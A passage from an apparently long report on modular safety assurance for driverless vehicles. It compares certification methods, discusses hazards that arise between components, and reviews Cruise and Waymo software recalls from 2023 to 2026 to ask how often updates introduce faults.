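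Chen and colleagues divide the argument by stage of development instead of by component. They list 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating vehicles in service. Each stage has five subcases, on its people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and five more on how the company measures them. That makes at least 150 subcases in total. The paper works through the materials used for requirements, the people who test and the methods used after release. For example, the evidence that suitable people ran the tests is their CVs and a report on their qualifications. These are templates for evidence and include no driving results. Engineers fill in spreadsheets, and the software that would turn these into diagrams does not exist yet.

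| Method | What the researchers tried it on | Trial on a real road vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts (Vin and colleagues) | Simplified car and drone in simulation | No |
| Guarantees by situation (Herd and colleagues) | Object detector and recorded driving data | No |
| Conditional certificates (Schneider and colleagues) | Worked example of a tractor | No |
| Labels for product lines (Murphy and colleagues) | Model of an infusion pump | No |
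| Regenerated arguments (Abeywickrama and colleagues) | Model of an inspection robot | No |
| Assurance 2.0 (Chen and colleagues) | Part of the safety case for Wayve's system | No road results reported |

### Hazards between the parts

The main objection to certifying a vehicle in parts is that individually safe parts can be unsafe in combination. Schneider and colleagues accept this themselves, writing that safety is "not a purely modular property".

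Suppose the old lidar recorded when it measured each distance, while the new one records when it finishes a scan, up to 0.1 seconds later. Both send valid messages, and every part passes its own tests. But the driving software now treats the readings as more recent than they are, so the shuttle can be 0.8 metres closer to a child than the software calculates.

Engineers can add a definition of the recorded time to the contract. That protects against the same mistake next time but not against interactions that nobody has found. Vin and colleagues also require an argument, if necessary a machine-checked proof, that the contracts together imply the claim about the whole vehicle. A proof about the shuttle's stopping distance would have to define the age of a reading, so it would probably expose this gap. The shuttle could also gather evidence at run time by comparing its wheel speed with how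 fast the lidar distance to a wall shrinks, although that check would miss a constant delay.

Murphy and colleagues point out that engineers who write a separate argument for each feature must either look for every interaction between features, which may amount to checking every product, or accept an incomplete analysis. Murphy and colleagues' own software analyses all valid combinations of features together, but it can find only interactions that the model contains, and a model of the shuttle might well leave out how a lidar records time.

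The maker therefore still needs to test the complete shuttle after replacing a part, but contracts help it choose the tests. It can skip tests of the brakes' internal workings and concentrate on the connections between the new lidar, the perception software and the shuttle's clock.

### When one network does the driving

A single end-to-end network is harder to certify in parts because it has few parts to separate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that arguments based on understanding each component do not fully apply to large neural networks. The paper is about generative AI, not vehicles, but an end-to-end driving network raises the same difficulty.

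If the shuttle used such a network, the new lidar would affect far more of the safety case. The maker would have to retrain the network, and retraining can change how the shuttle brakes, keeps its lane and gives way. There would also be no separate claim about the planner to reuse, as there was in the table above.

One reply is that contracts still work for the components around the network. The safety evidence for the brakes, the doors and a monitor with its own sensors remains valid as long as none of them uses data from the new lidar. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each service in a vehicle separately, provided each meets its specification. But the specification for a network that does all the driving would have to describe the whole driving task.

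Another reply is to divide the argument differently, as Chen and colleagues do. After a change of lidar, their subcases on the test staff and on incident procedures could be kept, while those on requirements and training data would need work. But the subcases that could be kept concern how the company operates, and the evidence that the vehicle stops for a child would have to be collected again.

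The maker could also divide the evidence by situation, as Herd and colleagues do for a detector. That would show which situations, such as wet roads at night, need more tests after a network is retrained. Retraining could still change how the network performs in the other situations.

A maker that expects frequent sensor replacements therefore has a reason to keep perception and planning separate, even if a single network drives somewhat better.

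## What has happened when driverless fleets changed their software?

The shuttle is invented, but companies have changed the software of real driverless fleets for years. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where a company that recalls a product has to give NHTSA a dated account of how it found the defect and decided to act. In a recall of a driverless fleet, the operator usually owns the cars and sends them new software, often before it files the report, so the cars rarely go to a workshop.

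### How an operator decides that a release may drive

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review before deployment, based on the principle that the vehicle must not pose an unreasonable risk. Once the cars are driving, Waymo checks whether they meet the metrics used to approve them. In 2025 Waymo engineers described the review of each new release as an estimate of the risk that would remain if that version went into service.

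According to Waymo's recall reports, a software release dated 20 August 2025 took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet. Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent fix outside the normal schedule. A separate Waymo Safety Board decides on recalls. No outside authority has to approve a release before it goes out.

*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) sets out a step-by-step release process for UNICARagil, a German research project rather than a commercial fleet, which demonstrated four prototypes to the public. The project paid an outside expert to review its safety concept. BMW, which has customers on the road, runs each new software version on stored data from its track tests, as described earlier.

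Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi service in China. Online software updates there need the industry ministry's approval, so a company's own review is not meant to be final. Baidu has published much less than Waymo about the criteria it uses in its own review.

### Cruise and the woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car started pulling over out of traffic, as programmed, and dragged her about six metres.

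Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but Cruise's engineers had not made sure that the car would stay put if a person was underneath it. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, finding such a fault on the road would take 30 million to 300 million miles, and Cruise had driven about five million without a driver.

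California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to the state, Cruise had not disclosed at its first meeting with officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash. In November 2023 it recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash. It also hired an outside engineering firm to examine the cause. Cruise never showed that the repair worked in driverless service, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

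### The school buses

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking vehicles with priority, including school buses. With the new predictions, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this happened only from that release onwards. As with the shuttle's slower perception software, a change to one part of the software made an older part unsafe.

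Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, though none had hit anyone.

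Waymo's report does not list the tests that the August release had passed. The software would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped for the bus, because the mistake came afterwards.

Waymo validated the fix itself. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Its Safety Board also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district had counted 19 in all and asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children travelled to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office then wrote to ask whether Waymo had a suitable fix and planned a recall.

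The incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents came after Waymo had declared the repair complete. The fix may have removed only one of several causes, or a later release may have brought the problem back. NHTSA has not yet determined which.

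### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Five months later, its cars began to drive into construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put mitigations in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
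| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and starts to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes; Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo stops freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall without a finished remedy |

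NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first half of this chronology, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the later filing. Each remedy dealt with the latest form of the problem. After April, Waymo improved the cars' awareness of closures, but in May cars got in between the cones. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to help more. Less than four months later, cars were in closed lanes again.

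Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. By the 3/p rule, the whole fleet would probably have exposed a fault this common within two weeks. A trial with 100 of Waymo's 4,488 cars, each doing an average share of the freeway driving, would have needed about 20 months. The rule assumes that failures are independent, but five cars made the same mistake on 19 April and seven did on 18 May. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, others can too.

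California could ban Waymo from its freeways because it issues the company's permit. An official cited three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A Waymo had also briefly used the shoulder while trying to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The restriction lasts until Waymo has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public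 Safety’*). In June, by contrast, Waymo had decided for itself when to return.

### Floods, poles and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but its software did not require it to stop, and it drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers every software version since March 2022, so Waymo did not trace the fault to a recent release. The company's chronology starts on 20 April, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

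Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the ODD, changing its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. Such a restriction is quicker than a software repair and needs little new evidence, because the cars stop driving in conditions they had handled badly. But it depends on predicting which roads will flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, and NHTSA ordered it to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

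The second recall of 19 November 2026 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo followed an officer's signals, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver told to wait would remember the instruction if a bus then hid the officer, but somebody has to specify that behaviour for a machine. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the repair on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

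Waymo's three earlier recalls were simpler. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software mispredicted how the pickup would move while being towed at an odd angle. In May 2024 a car hit a utility pole in an alley, and in May 2025 Waymo recalled software that had let cars run into chains and gates. Waymo had already updated the fleet before each recall.

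### Which kind of fault prevails

| Recall | Origin of the fault | Remedy | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Gap in the requirements | Update | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, towed truck, 2024 | Gap | Update | No repeat among the later recalls |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Gap | Update and new map data | No repeat among the later recalls |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2025 | Gap | Update | No repeat among the later recalls |
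| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Introduced by an update | Update | Incidents continued |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Gap | Narrower ODD | Final remedy still missing in May 2026 |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | Gap | Update | Happened again |
| Waymo, police signals, 2026 | Probably a gap | Update | Too recent to judge |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 2026 | Gap left by the June repair | No freeway driving | No fix yet |

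Eight of these nine faults were gaps in the developers' requirements for the vehicle, and an update introduced only one. Developers used updates to fix seven of the faults. Three of those fixes seem to have lasted, two did not, and two have not really been tested.

Rerunning the old tests before each release would therefore have caught at most one of the nine faults, and only if those tests included a school bus that stayed stopped for long enough. The freeway cases also show that a company can expose an old gap without writing new code, by sending its cars onto new roads.

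In the school bus, construction zone and Cruise cases, two reasonable rules also conflicted and the software followed the wrong one. The conflicts were between staying behind a school bus and keeping out of its way, between avoiding a hazard and respecting a line of cones, and between staying put and clearing the lane. The software would have passed a test of either rule by itself.

### What the public record leaves out

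The count covers only faults that reached the road and led to a recall. Nobody outside the companies knows how many regressions they caught before release. Updates may therefore introduce faults far more often than one in nine suggests, with tests stopping most of them. If so, the release process works better than the recalls alone imply.

The number of releases is also missing. Suppose Waymo put out one a month from 2024 to 2026, 36 in all, and only the August 2025 release made the cars less safe. We could then be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one release in eight makes the cars less safe.

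Companies write the recall reports themselves and often give little detail. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in its reports on the school buses, the floods and the June construction zones. It explained the cause of the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form, but for the floods it described only what the car did. An outside reader could not tell from that report whether a software release had made the cars worse at handling water.
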